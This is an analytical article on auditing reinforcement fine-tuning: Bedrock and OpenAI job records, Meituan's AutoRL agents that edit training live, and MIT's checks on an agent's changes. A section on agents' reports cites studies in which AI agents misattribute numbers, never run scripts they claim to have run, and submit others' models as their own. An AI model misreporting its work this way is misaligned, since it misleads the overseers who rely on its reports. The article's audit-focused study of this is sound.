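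The small set of new weights comes from a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights unchanged. LoRA's rank determines how many weights it adds, and AWS uses a rank of 32.

At the water company, the longest complaints may well be the most complicated. If the limit on prompt length excludes them, the model won't be trained on cases with three interruptions and a disputed meter reading. The number of uploaded complaints would not show this, so a record needs the number left after filtering, or at least the length limit.

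AWS's *RFTHyperParameters* lists the eight settings for Nova, all optional. They include the learning rate, the number of answers per prompt (2 to 16) and the number of passes through the data (1 to 50). None sets a random seed, so a customer cannot use these settings to repeat the same random draws.

Copying settings from an example can also lead to a poor choice. The sample job in AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* uses a learning rate of 0.00001, while the best-practices guide recommends 0.0001. AWS based that advice partly on an experiment that tested rates across seven orders of magnitude, using a small Qwen model and 1,000 school maths problems. With LoRA, the best rates were between about 0.0001 and 0.001, and training could collapse at rates well outside that range. The experiment used a LoRA rank of 1, so the best rate for the commercial service may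 differ. Still, a developer who copied the sample would train at a tenth of the recommended rate, and nothing in the job record would mark this as unusual.

### The 66% gain

AWS's launch announcement claims "66% accuracy gains on average over base models", while the user guide says "up to 66% on average" and the best-practices guide says "up to 66%". An average gain of 66% is a much stronger claim than a maximum gain of 66%. None of the three documents names the tasks, gives the number of tests or explains how AWS measured accuracy.

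They also don't make clear whether 66% is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. A base model that gets half its answers right can't gain 66 points, but a relative gain of 66% would take it to 83%. A relative gain is therefore more plausible, though the water company would still have little idea what to expect on refunds.

AWS publishes some detail about individual runs. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs* describes training gpt-oss-20b on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model's average reward rises from about 0.56 to between 0.85 and 0.97, a relative gain of 52% to 73%. This gain is compatible with the headline figure, but it was measured on the training problems. Maths problems with one correct answer also suit RFT better than most office work.

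### What the customer gets back

For Nova, Bedrock charts the average, highest and lowest reward during training, the length and variety of the answers, and the size of the updates. AWS also saves step-by-step training metrics to a file in the customer's own storage and includes the settings in the job record. For open-weight models, AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for open-weight models using OpenAI APIs* shows how to list a job's events and checkpoints. Each checkpoint comes with its step number and validation results, and the customer can send it prompts.

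These measurements can expose some problems. For instance, AWS warns that if answers grow much longer while rewards rise, the model may have learned that the reward function favours length. The developer could then read some answers and correct the reward function.

Other measurements are easy to misread. In AWS's sample event from the fourth training step, the average advantage is 0.014, and AWS explains that a value near zero means the critic is well calibrated. A critic is a second network that predicts rewards in algorithms such as PPO. GRPO in its usual form has no critic and uses the group's average reward instead. The advantages in each group therefore cancel out, as they do in the table of refunds, and their average stays close to zero whether training goes well or badly. A developer who relied on AWS's explanation would wrongly take this as a good sign.

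An auditor might use the same event to infer how many answers the sample job generates per prompt, which the job doesn't specify. The job processes four prompts per step, and the average answer length is 519.09375 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Multiplying that average by the number of answers gives a whole number of tokens only if the number of answers is a multiple of 32. This suggests eight answers per prompt, though reporting the number directly would be simpler.

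Because the reward chart shows averages, it also would not show the developer that his reward function had been giving 0.8 to polite letters with the wrong refund. He can save the individual answers and scores himself, because Bedrock sends the answers to his function for scoring. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, each answer arrives with an identifier and the full conversation. A few extra lines of code could store the answer, its score, the time and the version of the function.

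### Which model went in, and which came out

The record names the base model but contains no digest of it. Nova 2 Lite's identifier, `amazon.nova-2-lite-v1:0:256k`, includes a version. For the open-weight models, AWS's *Fine-tune open-weight models using OpenAI-compatible APIs* lists only names such as `openai.gpt-oss-20b`. The developer could download the public weights of gpt-oss-20b and compute their digest, but he could not compare it with Amazon's copy. The two are probably the same model, but providers sometimes convert weights to a less precise number format to save memory, and the name would not show whether Amazon had done this.

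AWS keeps the tuned model in storage that it manages, linked to the customer's account. Its RFT guides end with using the model inside Bedrock and include no step for downloading the weights. Unless AWS confirms that he can export them, the developer should assume that he can't compute a digest of his own model and can identify it only by the name that Bedrock assigns.

### A multiplier without a base rate

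For Nova, the customer sets the learning rate directly. For open-weight models, the customer sets a `learning_rate_multiplier`, which is applied to a base rate that AWS's guides to these jobs don't give. The walkthrough recommends a multiplier below 1.0 for stability, directly after an example that uses 1.0.

If the developer chooses a multiplier of 0.5, the model trains at a learning rate of 0.00005 when the base rate is 0.0001, but at 0.000005 when the base rate is 0.00001. In AWS's experiment, differences of this size affected the result. The multiplier spares a non-expert from choosing an unfamiliar number, and "half the usual rate" is easier to understand than 0.00005. But if AWS later changed the base rate, an identical job request would train the model differently. An engineer who wanted to repeat the training on another company's computers would have to guess the rate. AWS could fix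 this by adding the actual rate to the job record.

### Reward programs that change after the job starts

A reward program for Bedrock runs on Lambda, AWS's service for small programs, and the job record refers to it by an address. In AWS's sample jobs, that address ends with the program's name. AWS's *LambdaGraderConfig* allows a version after the name but does not require one.

According to AWS's *Manage Lambda function versions*, an address without a version runs the latest code, which each new deployment overwrites. Suppose the developer trains the refund model with the first reward program in March and replaces it with the second in May. An auditor who follows the address in June finds the second program, which gives 0.8 for a wrong refund, and may blame it for mistakes that have another cause.

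A change could also take effect during training, since a Nova job can take a few hours and Bedrock calls the program throughout. If a colleague deployed the second version at noon, the model would presumably train on one reward in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The job record would contain the same address whether or not the program changed. A developer who finds an error in the grader during a job may have good reason to fix it, but the record should show when the change was made.

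The developer can solve this with one command, which publishes a version whose code can't change. The developer then uses an address ending in the version number, such as `:7`, which AWS never reuses. An alias, such as "production", is a weaker reference because its owner can point it at a different version later. According to AWS's *Lambda Version Control*, the company's CloudTrail activity log records new versions, so an auditor can see when each one appeared.

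The reward can change even when the code does not. Under one Lambda setting, AWS automatically updates the language software that runs a published version. The code can also use external services and AI judges, according to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for open-weight models*. If the refund checker looks up the company's current rates, a price change in April changes the correct answers without anyone editing the code.

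### AI judges

Suppose the developer also wants clear explanations and has another language model score them from 0 to 1. For Nova, he can choose this judge from Bedrock's models and write its instructions, and Bedrock turns his choices into a Lambda program. The record should include the judge's instructions and exact version, because if the supplier updates the judge under the same name, the reward changes even though the developer has changed nothing.

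With GRPO, some changes of this kind are harmless. If the new judge gives every answer 0.1 less, or halves every score, the advantages stay the same, because the algorithm compares each answer only with its group. If the new judge starts giving long explanations higher scores, the advantages change and the model learns to write longer letters. An auditor could test for this by having the current judge rescore a few hundred saved answers and checking whether it still ranks them the same way. Because a judge can score the same answer differently each time, she should have it score each answer several times before concluding that it has changed. The test only works if someone saved the answers with their original scores.

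### OpenAI's version and its closure

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a similar service for one model, o4-mini. Customers put the complete grader in the job request, including any instructions for an AI judge and the formula that combines the scores. In OpenAI's example, half the reward depends on a correct classification and half on a judge's score for the explanation. Anyone who has the request can see this weighting without looking for a separate program.

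| | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reward program | An address, with an optional version | Full text in the job request |
| AI judge | A Bedrock model, which the reward program calls | A dated version, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` |
| Base model | A name, with a version for Nova | A dated version, `o4-mini-2025-04-16` |
| Answers and scores | The customer's program can save them | Saved automatically at each validation step |
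| Checkpoints | Listed for open-weight models, with step and results | The three with the highest validation reward |

OpenAI's approach makes a policy easier to trace, although a dated name only identifies a version. Keeping the three best checkpoints also brings back the selection bias of automatic tuning, so customers should use new questions to test the checkpoint they deploy.

These records may not last. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026 and will stop accepting jobs from existing ones on 6 January 2027. It scheduled o4-mini and the models tuned from it to shut down on 23 October 2026. The saved answers and scores were in Evals, a separate product due to close on 30 November. On that schedule, customers would lose their tuned models first and much of the evidence about the training five weeks later. Those who had copied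 the answers could still study how the model had behaved, but could not test it on new questions. Microsoft (2026) was also offering RFT for o4-mini on its own cloud in April, and OpenAI's dates do not necessarily apply there.

### What an outside auditor could check

A managed service can keep better records than a customer would. Bedrock automatically collects the same measurements for every job, while ARLO draws its heatmaps only on request. Bedrock also prevents some mistakes by checking the format of the training data and capping the learning rate for Nova at 0.001, so a mistyped 0.1 should fail immediately instead of ruining a run. OpenAI tested tuned models in 13 categories of harmful content, blocked models that failed too often, and recorded which categories they had failed.

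Access control is another advantage. AWS's *Access and security for open-weight models* notes that RFT needs extra permissions because it runs the customer's reward program. The water company can limit who may change that program, and could give an auditor read-only access to the records. On a developer's laptop, anyone with the password could edit both the program and its history.

With that access, the auditor could compare the training data with the original complaints, read the published version of the reward program and follow the rewards step by step. She could not inspect Amazon's training software, and without the seed she could not expect a second run to produce an identical model. A contract or the law may entitle her to more information from the supplier than the ordinary job record contains.

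She could still test the model's behaviour. Suppose the company runs the model on 500 complaints the day it goes into service, saves the answers and finds 90% of the refunds correct. If the model later scores 85% on the same complaints, chance is an unlikely explanation, and she should look for a change in the model or in how the company uses it. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because two different models can both get 90% right.

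The open-weight models have a practical advantage for a customer who expects an audit. If the developer keeps the complaints, the reward program, the judge's instructions and the settings, another engineer can download gpt-oss-20b and train it with GRPO on other computers. She would have to estimate the learning rate and would get a somewhat different model. But if her model also tended to pay £50 instead of £40, the cause would probably be the company's data, its reward program or the base model, rather than anything specific to Bedrock. Nobody outside Amazon can run this check on Nova 2 Lite unless Amazon releases its weights.

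## Meituan's AutoRL: AI agents that change the training while it runs

On Bedrock, a reward program can change in the middle of a job when a colleague deploys new code. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has built a system that makes such changes by design. *AutoRL* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that supervise a language model's RL training and change its reward, data and settings while it runs.

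Its users are RL researchers who do not want to monitor their training runs around the clock. They still supply the starting model, training data, objective and computing budget, and decide which settings the agents may change. No non-experts took part in the experiments. But supervising training is one of the parts of RL that a dam operator could not do herself, so a product for non-experts might well include such agents.

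### Four watchers, three proposers and an orchestrator

Four agents, called Perceptors, watch the run. One follows numerical signals such as gradients and losses, another reads the model's answers and their rewards, a third tracks the test scores, and the fourth looks for stalls and crashes. If none of them reports a problem, training continues.

Three Proposers start a discussion when there is a problem or when a long enough series of tests passes without a new best score. The Tuner suggests adjustments to existing settings, the Innovator looks for new mechanisms, and the Reviewer searches the code for faults. Each makes a diagnosis from the same frozen evidence before seeing the others' diagnoses. They then criticise, merge, revise or withdraw their proposals over at most five rounds, and vote. A two-to-one majority is enough, and the system keeps the dissenting view.

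An eighth agent, the Orchestrator, can approve the recommendation, defer it, reject it or ask for more evidence. Only the Orchestrator may authorise a change to the live run.

### Live changes and restarts

Tang and colleagues describe the state of a run as x = (θ, z, c). Here θ stands for the model's weights, c for the recipe in force, and z for everything else the training software keeps track of, such as its position in the data. The agents can apply a change δ in two ways:

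Live: (θ, z, c) → (θ, z, c ⊕ δ)

Restart: (θ, z, c) → (θ_b, z_b, c ⊕ δ)

The symbol ⊕ means "with the change applied", and b is a saved checkpoint. A live change leaves the current weights as they are and affects only the training that follows. A restart stops the run, restores the weights and running state from checkpoint b, and continues with the new recipe. The agents use restarts to recover from crashes and to make changes that the software can't make while running, such as edits to the training code.

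The training software records the step at which a live change takes effect and the version of the code behind it, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on an agent's report that the change happened. The auditor does need every control file in full, because each file lists all the live changes that should be active. If a new file omits an earlier change, that setting returns to its launch value.

### Results on mathematics

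The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on 17,390 maths problems with GRPO. Tang and colleagues compared Meituan's AutoRL with a fixed recipe and with a "general agent", OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which supervised the training by itself. Codex and Meituan's agents ran on the same underlying model. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the model trained with AutoRL scored 66.67%, compared with 46.67% for the fixed recipe and 50.00% for Codex's training.

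The article doesn't name the checkpoint behind these scores, but readers can identify it with simple arithmetic. During training, the system regularly tested the model on 190 problems from four competitions, with two answers per problem. The table uses these totals to convert the published percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| Competition | Answers | Meituan's AutoRL | Fixed recipe | General agent |
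|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 60 | 40 | 28 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 60 | 34 | 27 | 26 |
| HMMT 2025 | 60 | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Beyond AIME | 200 | 65 | 52 | 50 |
| Total | 380 | 158 (41.58%) | 119 (31.32%) | 122 (32.11%) |

Each of the three totals matches, to two decimal places, the best score its run reached during training. Tang and colleagues write that they sampled four answers per problem for their final results, but the totals almost certainly come from each run's best test during training, which for Meituan's AutoRL was at step 180.

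Picking the best of many test scores brings back the selection bias of automatic tuning. The bias favors this run, because Tang and colleagues tested it every 5 steps and the fixed recipe only every 10, but it is probably small compared with the lead. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built a similar system at ByteDance, retested 23 of their strongest checkpoints. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores, but across all 23 the average drop was only 0.4 points. At step 190, which nobody picked for its score, Meituan's AutoRL still led the fixed recipe by 37.89% to 30.26%.

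A more serious problem is that the agents saw the overall scores on these four competitions throughout the run and used them to decide what to change. The Proposers could not see the test questions, but they could still favour changes that happened to suit those questions. The agents did not use the other five benchmarks to make these decisions. Meituan's AutoRL beat the fixed recipe on all five, by 9.75 points on a set of olympiad problems and by 1 to 3 points on general knowledge and coding.

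Tang and colleagues report only one run of each method, so they can't show how much the lead depends on the random seed. The lead does depend on the supervising model. When they replaced OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol with Z.ai's glm-5.2 in all eight roles, the best score fell from 41.58% to 32.89%, barely above the general agent's. A record of such a run should therefore name the exact supervising model.

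### From 131 proposals to 20 changes

The agents held 168 discussions over 273 training steps. The Proposers suggested no change in about three-quarters of their first-round submissions. The rest contained 131 candidates for new changes, which the agents narrowed to 51 joint recommendations through discussion. The Orchestrator approved 28 of these, deferred 21 and rejected two. Twenty changes reached the training, 17 of them live, and the agents later withdrew four.

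Of the 131 candidates, 110 concerned the grader (the program that marks the model's answers) or the data. Only three would have changed the learning rule, and none of those was used. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,338 attempts by AI agents to train small language models. The agents changed their training strategy in only 74 of 3,557 transitions between training runs (2.1%). If a researcher gives such agents a poor algorithm, the agents will probably tune it rather than replace it.

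### The ancestry of the best policy

Tang and colleagues list eight of the 20 changes, with the step at which each took effect. All eight came before step 180, so readers can reconstruct much of the best policy's history.

| Steps | Number of steps | New in the recipe | How it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | The original recipe, with a faulty grader | At launch |
| 101–107 | 7 | A repair to how the grader matches answers to multiple-choice options | Restart from checkpoint 100 |
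| 108–110 | 3 | An entropy coefficient of 0.001 (previously 0), to encourage more varied answers | Live |
| 111–120 | 10 | A penalty of 0.02 for wrong answers that repeat themselves | Live |
| 121–128 | 8 | An entropy coefficient of 0.002 | Live |
| 129–135 | 7 | An entropy coefficient of 0.003 | Live |
| 136–152 | 17 | Corrections to two reference answers | Restart from checkpoint 135 |
| 153–170 | 18 | An entropy coefficient of 0.004 | Live |
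| 171–180 | 10 | A further refinement of the option matching | Live |

The policy was trained under at least nine recipes. There may have been more, because the article doesn't give dates for the other 12 changes. The last recipe was used for 10 of the 180 steps, so a conventional record of the final settings would describe less than 6% of the training.

The grader was faulty for the first 100 steps, more than half the total. Suppose a question offers 12 as option B and the model answers "12". If the grader accepts only "B", it marks the correct answer wrong, and training makes that answer less likely. Each step used 128 questions, so if no question was repeated, training had covered about 12,800 of the 17,390 before the repair. Tang and colleagues don't report how many of those questions the fault affected.

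The same arithmetic suggests that one of the two restarts hardly mattered. By step 135 the model had trained on almost the whole set once, so it had probably trained on each of the two wrong reference answers about once, among more than 17,000 questions. An auditor can learn the sequence of events from a list of changes, but she can't judge how important a change was from the effort that went into it.

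### Changes that the agents took back

The agents undid four of their changes, all while training continued. Tang and colleagues consider this an advantage because the model keeps what it has learned. The general agent instead went back to earlier checkpoints, and spent 122 of its 273 steps repeating parts of the run.

The update rule implies that undoing a change live doesn't remove its effect on the weights, a drawback they don't discuss. Suppose the agents double a penalty at step 200 and undo this live at step 210. The recipe c is then the same as at step 199, but the weights θ still include the ten updates made under the doubled penalty, and all later training builds on them. Only returning to a checkpoint from before the change would remove its effect on the weights.

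This is an inference from the rule, and the lasting effect may be tiny, since later training can undo a brief mistake. Even so, a record must include abandoned changes. An engineer who compares the settings at steps 199 and 210 finds no difference, so without those entries she would miss part of the policy's training. Tang and colleagues don't say when the four withdrawals happened, so readers can't tell whether the step-180 policy had any training of this kind.

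### Fourteen days and eleven failures

In another experiment, Meituan's AutoRL supervised the training of a larger model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, on software engineering tasks. The run lasted 14.7 days and began on 224 GPUs. It failed 11 times, seven times because a calculation produced an invalid number. Training resumed from a checkpoint after each failure. The share of tasks that the model solved on the first attempt rose from 52.29% to a peak of 65.13% and ended at 63.20%.

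There was no comparison run, so it is unclear how much the agents contributed. According to the failure log, seven of the 11 recoveries were ordinary restarts from a checkpoint, which simpler software could have handled. In the other four, the agents started a new job or changed the settings. One repair switched on a more precise number format in part of the model, which caused the next failure. The agents then undid that change and kept the rest of the repair.

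A step number alone can't identify a policy. In this run, training resumed from checkpoint 22 three times under different settings, so "step 23" can refer to more than one set of weights. Meituan's AutoRL avoids this confusion by identifying each position by both its run and its step. It also records the parent run and starting checkpoint of every resumed run, much like a family tree in population-based training.

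The agents also changed the training data. They began with more than 700 tasks, cut them to 656 and then 453, and later restored 58 and removed another 55. An auditor would need the list of tasks for each stage to know what a given checkpoint was trained on. The tasks are private, so only Meituan could supply the list.

### A good record of events

Meituan's AutoRL records the evidence behind each discussion, the proposals, the dissenting views, the tests and their outcomes, every change, and the lineage of each checkpoint. This is probably more than most people record when they train models by hand. The agents' cached evidence also includes digests of its contents.

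Not every change passed all the formal stages. In two discussions from the run with glm-5.2, missing information prevented the system from formally completing the recommendation, and the Orchestrator reviewed the proposals directly and went ahead.

An engineer could retrain the step-180 policy without the agents, even after OpenAI had retired gpt-6.1-sol, by running the training software and applying each change at its recorded step. Rounding differences between GPUs might still give her a somewhat different model. She would need a record of every change, and the article lists only eight of them.

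A non-expert could read the debate behind each change, but she probably couldn't judge whether the argument was any good.

### Stated reasons and tested causes

The agents give two kinds of reasons, which deserve different levels of trust. Some concern what a piece of code does, and a simple test can settle them. In the run with glm-5.2, one Proposer suggested a new reward program meant to remove the penalty for cut-off answers. The Reviewer noticed that it could also drop the penalty for repetitive answers. Tang and colleagues later replayed the original and corrected versions on four made-up cases. A repetitive answer that should have scored 0.3 got 1.0 from the original version and 0.3 from the corrected one, so the Reviewer was right.

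Other reasons concern why the model improved, and these are much harder to check. On Qwen3-4B, the score had long been stuck below 30%. The agents raised the entropy coefficient to 0.003 at step 129, and the score rose from 29.21% at step 130 to 32.89% at step 135. Tang and colleagues write that stronger exploration "may contribute", alongside the earlier repairs to the reward.

That caution is justified, because the 3.7-point rise amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 380. If all the answers were independent, chance alone would typically move the difference between two such tests by about 3.3 points, though somewhat less here because both tests used the same questions. The later rise to 41.58% is too large to be this kind of chance variation, but by then the agents had made several more changes, and the model had begun a second pass through the questions, this time with a repaired grader.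 Any of these, alone or together, could explain the gain.

An experiment could separate them. For the change at step 129, a researcher could continue training one copy of the model with the old coefficient and another with the new one, and repeat this with several seeds. Doing so for all eight listed changes, with five seeds per setting and 50 steps per copy, would take 4,000 training steps, almost 15 times as many as the original run. Tang and colleagues understandably didn't do this, but without it nobody knows which changes helped.

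*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) reports such a test in a related field, using software that improves AI navigation agents by editing their design. Two optimisers each produced a package of edits to one navigation system, and the researchers added each edit on its own to the original system. One edit from the first package gained 5.7 points, compared with 5.6 for the full package, and one from the second gained 5.2, compared with 6.6. The other edits ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.3. The optimisers' own assessments of what had helped did not separate the useful edits from the rest.

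Agents can also defend wrong explanations despite evidence against them. In *Position* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to tell particles apart in simulated physics data, and four of 15 defended their method with physical explanations that their own data contradicted. Such errors could spread in systems where agents learn from earlier explanations. *TrainExplorer* (2026), for example, describes an agent that links changes in the score to changes in the recipe and stores its conclusions for later experiments.

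### Starting afresh or building on earlier training

Other companies have tried to make it easier to identify what caused a result by restricting what agents may do. At Amazon, Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, first let specialised agents build on one another's half-finished results, as Meituan's agents build on a running model. They abandoned this because each result then reflected "unobserved variance along with the intended change". In their final design, eight agents start each round from the same workspace, which a person has checked. One agent leaves the recipe unchanged, to show how much results vary by chance, and each of the others tries a different kind of change. Every agent files a summary of its changes, scores and failures.

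This should make the chain of recipes behind a policy much shorter than the nine at Meituan, and comparisons between recipes fairer, but it requires a full training run for every candidate. The approach produced a competitive model, which scored 0.86 in a public contest when the best human entry had 0.87. Shi and colleagues don't report a controlled comparison of their two designs, so the case against building on earlier results rests mainly on their experience and reasoning.

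*EvoTrainer* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Alibaba that builds each version on the last but, by default, changes one thing at a time. If it bundles several changes, it has to record why. A ledger stores the exact differences in code and settings between versions, and the decision to keep or drop each one. People approve every training run and every promotion of a new version, so the record can include the name of someone responsible.

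By contrast, Zhou and colleagues gave their agents almost complete freedom over the research. Four agents trained a small model for 104 hours and merged each other's checkpoints. The environment recorded all their requests and results and the parents of every checkpoint, so the agents didn't have to. Zhou and colleagues could therefore trace the final model through 22 tested ancestors, with contributions from all four agents.

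Within the first hour, all four agents chose the same public dataset as their main source, and none ever compared it with another under equal conditions. The lineage shows that the dataset went into the model, but not whether it was a good choice.

### Whether agents' reports match their files

An agent's summary of a run is weaker evidence than the files that the run produced. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) studied a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote papers on 15 research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an AI judge's integrity check. The researchers then traced 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run.

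At Meituan, the equivalent would be a report that attributes a score from step 200 to the step-180 policy. An auditor who only searched the files for the number would find it and accept it. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. The study's failure rate is uncertain, because a second AI judge passed twice as many papers as the first in a sample of 30.

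A training script can also mislead, because it may never have been run. Lim and colleagues counted a training run only if a command had started to change a model's weights, and 438 of the 1,338 attempts contained no such command. In one of their own experiments, an agent wrote a program for RL training and never ran it. More seriously, *PostTrainBench* (2026), which supplied the attempts they analysed, reports that some agents downloaded a model somebody else had trained and submitted it in place of their own. A record of which models each checkpoint came from would expose this, as long as the agents can't write the record themselves.

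Some findings are more favourable. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' descriptions of their software changes generally match the changes themselves, though describing an edit correctly is easier than explaining its effect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers read all the code and the raw exchanges with the models in two research projects. The agents had started with attractive claims and dropped them when the results were negative, but two projects are a small sample. By contrast, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the results could be verified.

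In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had an AI auditor look for methodological flaws in research by AI agents. When the auditor had only the finished paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as a coin toss. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%.

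## MIT's AutoResearch: testing each change an AI agent made

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an MIT system that reruns training to test an AI agent's changes, a step missing at Meituan. The agent, a language model, tunes the training of spacecraft controllers, and a separate set of checks then tests the best result. The controllers learn by imitating a solver that calculates optimal manoeuvres, not from rewards, so the system automates policy development but not RL. The same records and checks could be used in RL, where results usually vary more between random seeds.

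### Two tasks with a known best answer

In the rendezvous task, a spacecraft has 800 seconds to reach a target from a starting point up to about 100 metres away. The solver calculates the thrusts that get it there with the least effort. A neural network then learns to predict the solver's thrust from the position, velocity and time remaining, a method known as behavioural cloning. To test the network, Jain and Linares have it control the spacecraft without the solver from 128 new starting points and measure the spacecraft's average final distance from the target. Small errors in thrust add up during a flight, so the spacecraft can miss the target even if the network predicts each thrust closely.

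In the docking task, the spacecraft must stop 3 metres outside a spherical keep-out zone around another spacecraft. It starts on the far side, so the direct route leads through the zone. The score, for which lower is better, is

average final distance (in metres) + 10 × average share of the flight spent in the zone

The penalty alone would be a weak safeguard. A policy that stops 0.3 metres from the dock and spends 1% of the flight, or 24 seconds, inside the zone scores 0.4, which beats the target of 0.7. Jain and Linares therefore also require that the policy never enters the zone in the 128 tests and docks successfully in at least 80% of them.

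### What the agent writes down before each run

The agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, may change only the values of settings in a marked region of the training script, ten for rendezvous and twelve for docking. The physics, solver, data and test are outside that region. Each run prints a fixed metric on one line, and the software reads the score from that line, so the agent can't choose a more favorable metric afterwards.

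AutoResearch keeps two logs. One lists the completed experiments, whether their scores were good or bad. The other lists every proposal, including invalid ones, crashes and requests to stop. An auditor needs both to judge selection bias.

Before each run, the agent must state a hypothesis, the settings it will change, why the change should help, how it compares with the best result so far, and a numerical result that would count as failure. The software rejects any configuration the agent has already tried. It also prevents the agent from stopping until the agent has met the target or completed at least six experiments covering four kinds of setting.

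Predictions written in advance are harder to reinterpret later. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule used at Caltech for four-legged robots, some of them trained with RL. One change raised a score by 2.6 points, but the agent had predicted at least 3, so the system recorded the prediction as false. Across two versions of the system, 39 of 54 completed experiments had their predictions recorded as false. Jain and Linares don't report how often their agent's predictions came true, but anyone with the proposal log could count them.

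### The acceptance rule in numbers

During the search, the agent sees one run per configuration. The checks come afterwards. The first measures seed noise by training a fixed baseline configuration with several seeds, which gives an average score μ₀ and a standard deviation σ. The second trains the leading candidates again with seeds that the search did not use. A candidate with a new average μ passes if

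(μ₀ − μ) / σ ≥ 2

and if it meets any safety requirement on every seed.

For rendezvous, the baseline averaged 4.04 metres over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.26. A candidate therefore has to average 3.52 metres or less, which is two standard deviations below the baseline. Suppose the agent's best run scores 3.40, but ten fresh runs average 3.74. The candidate fails because it improves on the baseline by only 0.30 metres, or 1.2 standard deviations.

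That candidate might well be better than the baseline. If its scores vary as much as the baseline's, the difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.12 metres, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.30 metres. The rule requires a large improvement, which helps prevent false claims of improvement but also rejects small real gains.

The software also ignores a rerun if its training error is more than twice that of the original run. This rule is meant to exclude runs disturbed by an overloaded computer, but it could also exclude runs whose seed trains badly. A record should list any reruns excluded for this reason.

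### Results on both tasks

| | Rendezvous (metres) | Docking (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments by the agent | 57 | 23 |
| Baseline, ten seeds | 4.04 ± 0.26 | 8.45 ± 1.55 |
| Average needed to pass | 3.52 | 5.35, and safe on every seed |
| Agent's best single run | 0.094 | 0.33 |
| Accepted configuration, ten fresh seeds | 0.101 ± 0.007 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Margin, in standard deviations | 15.0 | 5.2 |
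| Best result of random search | 0.635 (60 trials) | 6.46 (24 trials, none met the safety requirement) |

In both tasks, the accepted settings differed from those that produced the best single run. For docking, the best run used a network with 128 units per layer and scored 0.33, but the same settings averaged a worse 0.61 on fresh seeds. The accepted network, with 256 units per layer, averaged 0.38 and varied much less.

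### Whether the agent beat random search

Jain and Linares write in their abstract that random search did not improve on the baseline by more than the seed noise in either task. This is correct for docking, where its best score was only 1.3 standard deviations better than the baseline, but their own figures contradict it for rendezvous. There, the best random configuration scored 0.635 metres, about 13 standard deviations better than the baseline. They did not rerun it with fresh seeds, but it would pass if those gave a similar average. The agent's margin of 15 therefore shows that its configuration easily beats the baseline, but is little evidence that finding such a configuration took an AI agent.

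The agent's policy was still about six times as accurate. However, random search sampled shorter training runs than the agent's winning policy used, and training length affected the results. Jain and Linares acknowledge this and call the rendezvous comparison suggestive.

The agent's lead over random search in the docking task also comes partly from its starting settings. One of the twelve settings switches on a safety filter, a program that adjusts the thrust when the spacecraft is about to enter the zone. The filter was on from the agent's first experiment, and the agent left it on. Random search switched it off in more than half of its trials, and all of the resulting policies entered the zone. The policies from its other trials stayed out but never learned to dock reliably.

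A language model also starts the search with prior knowledge. In *Prior or Feedback?*, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026) used one to tune networks that simulate physical equations. Its first proposal, made without any results, typically beat 91.7% of random configurations. When they swapped the scores of earlier experiments, its next proposal changed, so the model also used feedback. AutoResearch withholds the target and the baseline's score from the agent, but it can't remove the model's prior knowledge of training networks.

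Established tuners would be a stronger comparison, but the evidence on how agents perform against them is mixed. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tuned 14 settings of a small language model for 24 hours per method. The Bayesian tuner TPE reached an error of 0.977, random search 0.987, and an agent restricted to the same settings 0.990. In *AgentHPOBench*, Huai, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the reverse order on 30 tasks with only five trials each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.41, random search −0.03 and TPE −0.11, on a scale where 0 is the starting configuration and 1 is the published result.

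The number of trials may explain much of this disagreement, since TPE can learn little from five results and had about 300 in the first study. The two studies also used different language models. AutoResearch ran 57 and 23 experiments, which is between the numbers of trials in those studies, so it is hard to guess how TPE would have done there.

### Removing the edits one at a time

The third check tests which of the agent's edits produced the gain. The software resets one edited setting to its default, keeps the others, and trains again. For rendezvous, it counts the edit as necessary if the error grows by at least 0.26 metres, one standard deviation of the baseline. Otherwise it repeats the training with a second random seed, and counts the edit as unnecessary if the average change is below 0.13 metres.

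Five edits proved necessary: those to the number of demonstrations, the length of training, the learning rate, and the network's width and depth. The other four edits, to batch size, weight decay, gradient clipping and the activation function, made no clear difference individually. But resetting all four together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so Jain and Linares kept them, concluding that they matter only in combination.

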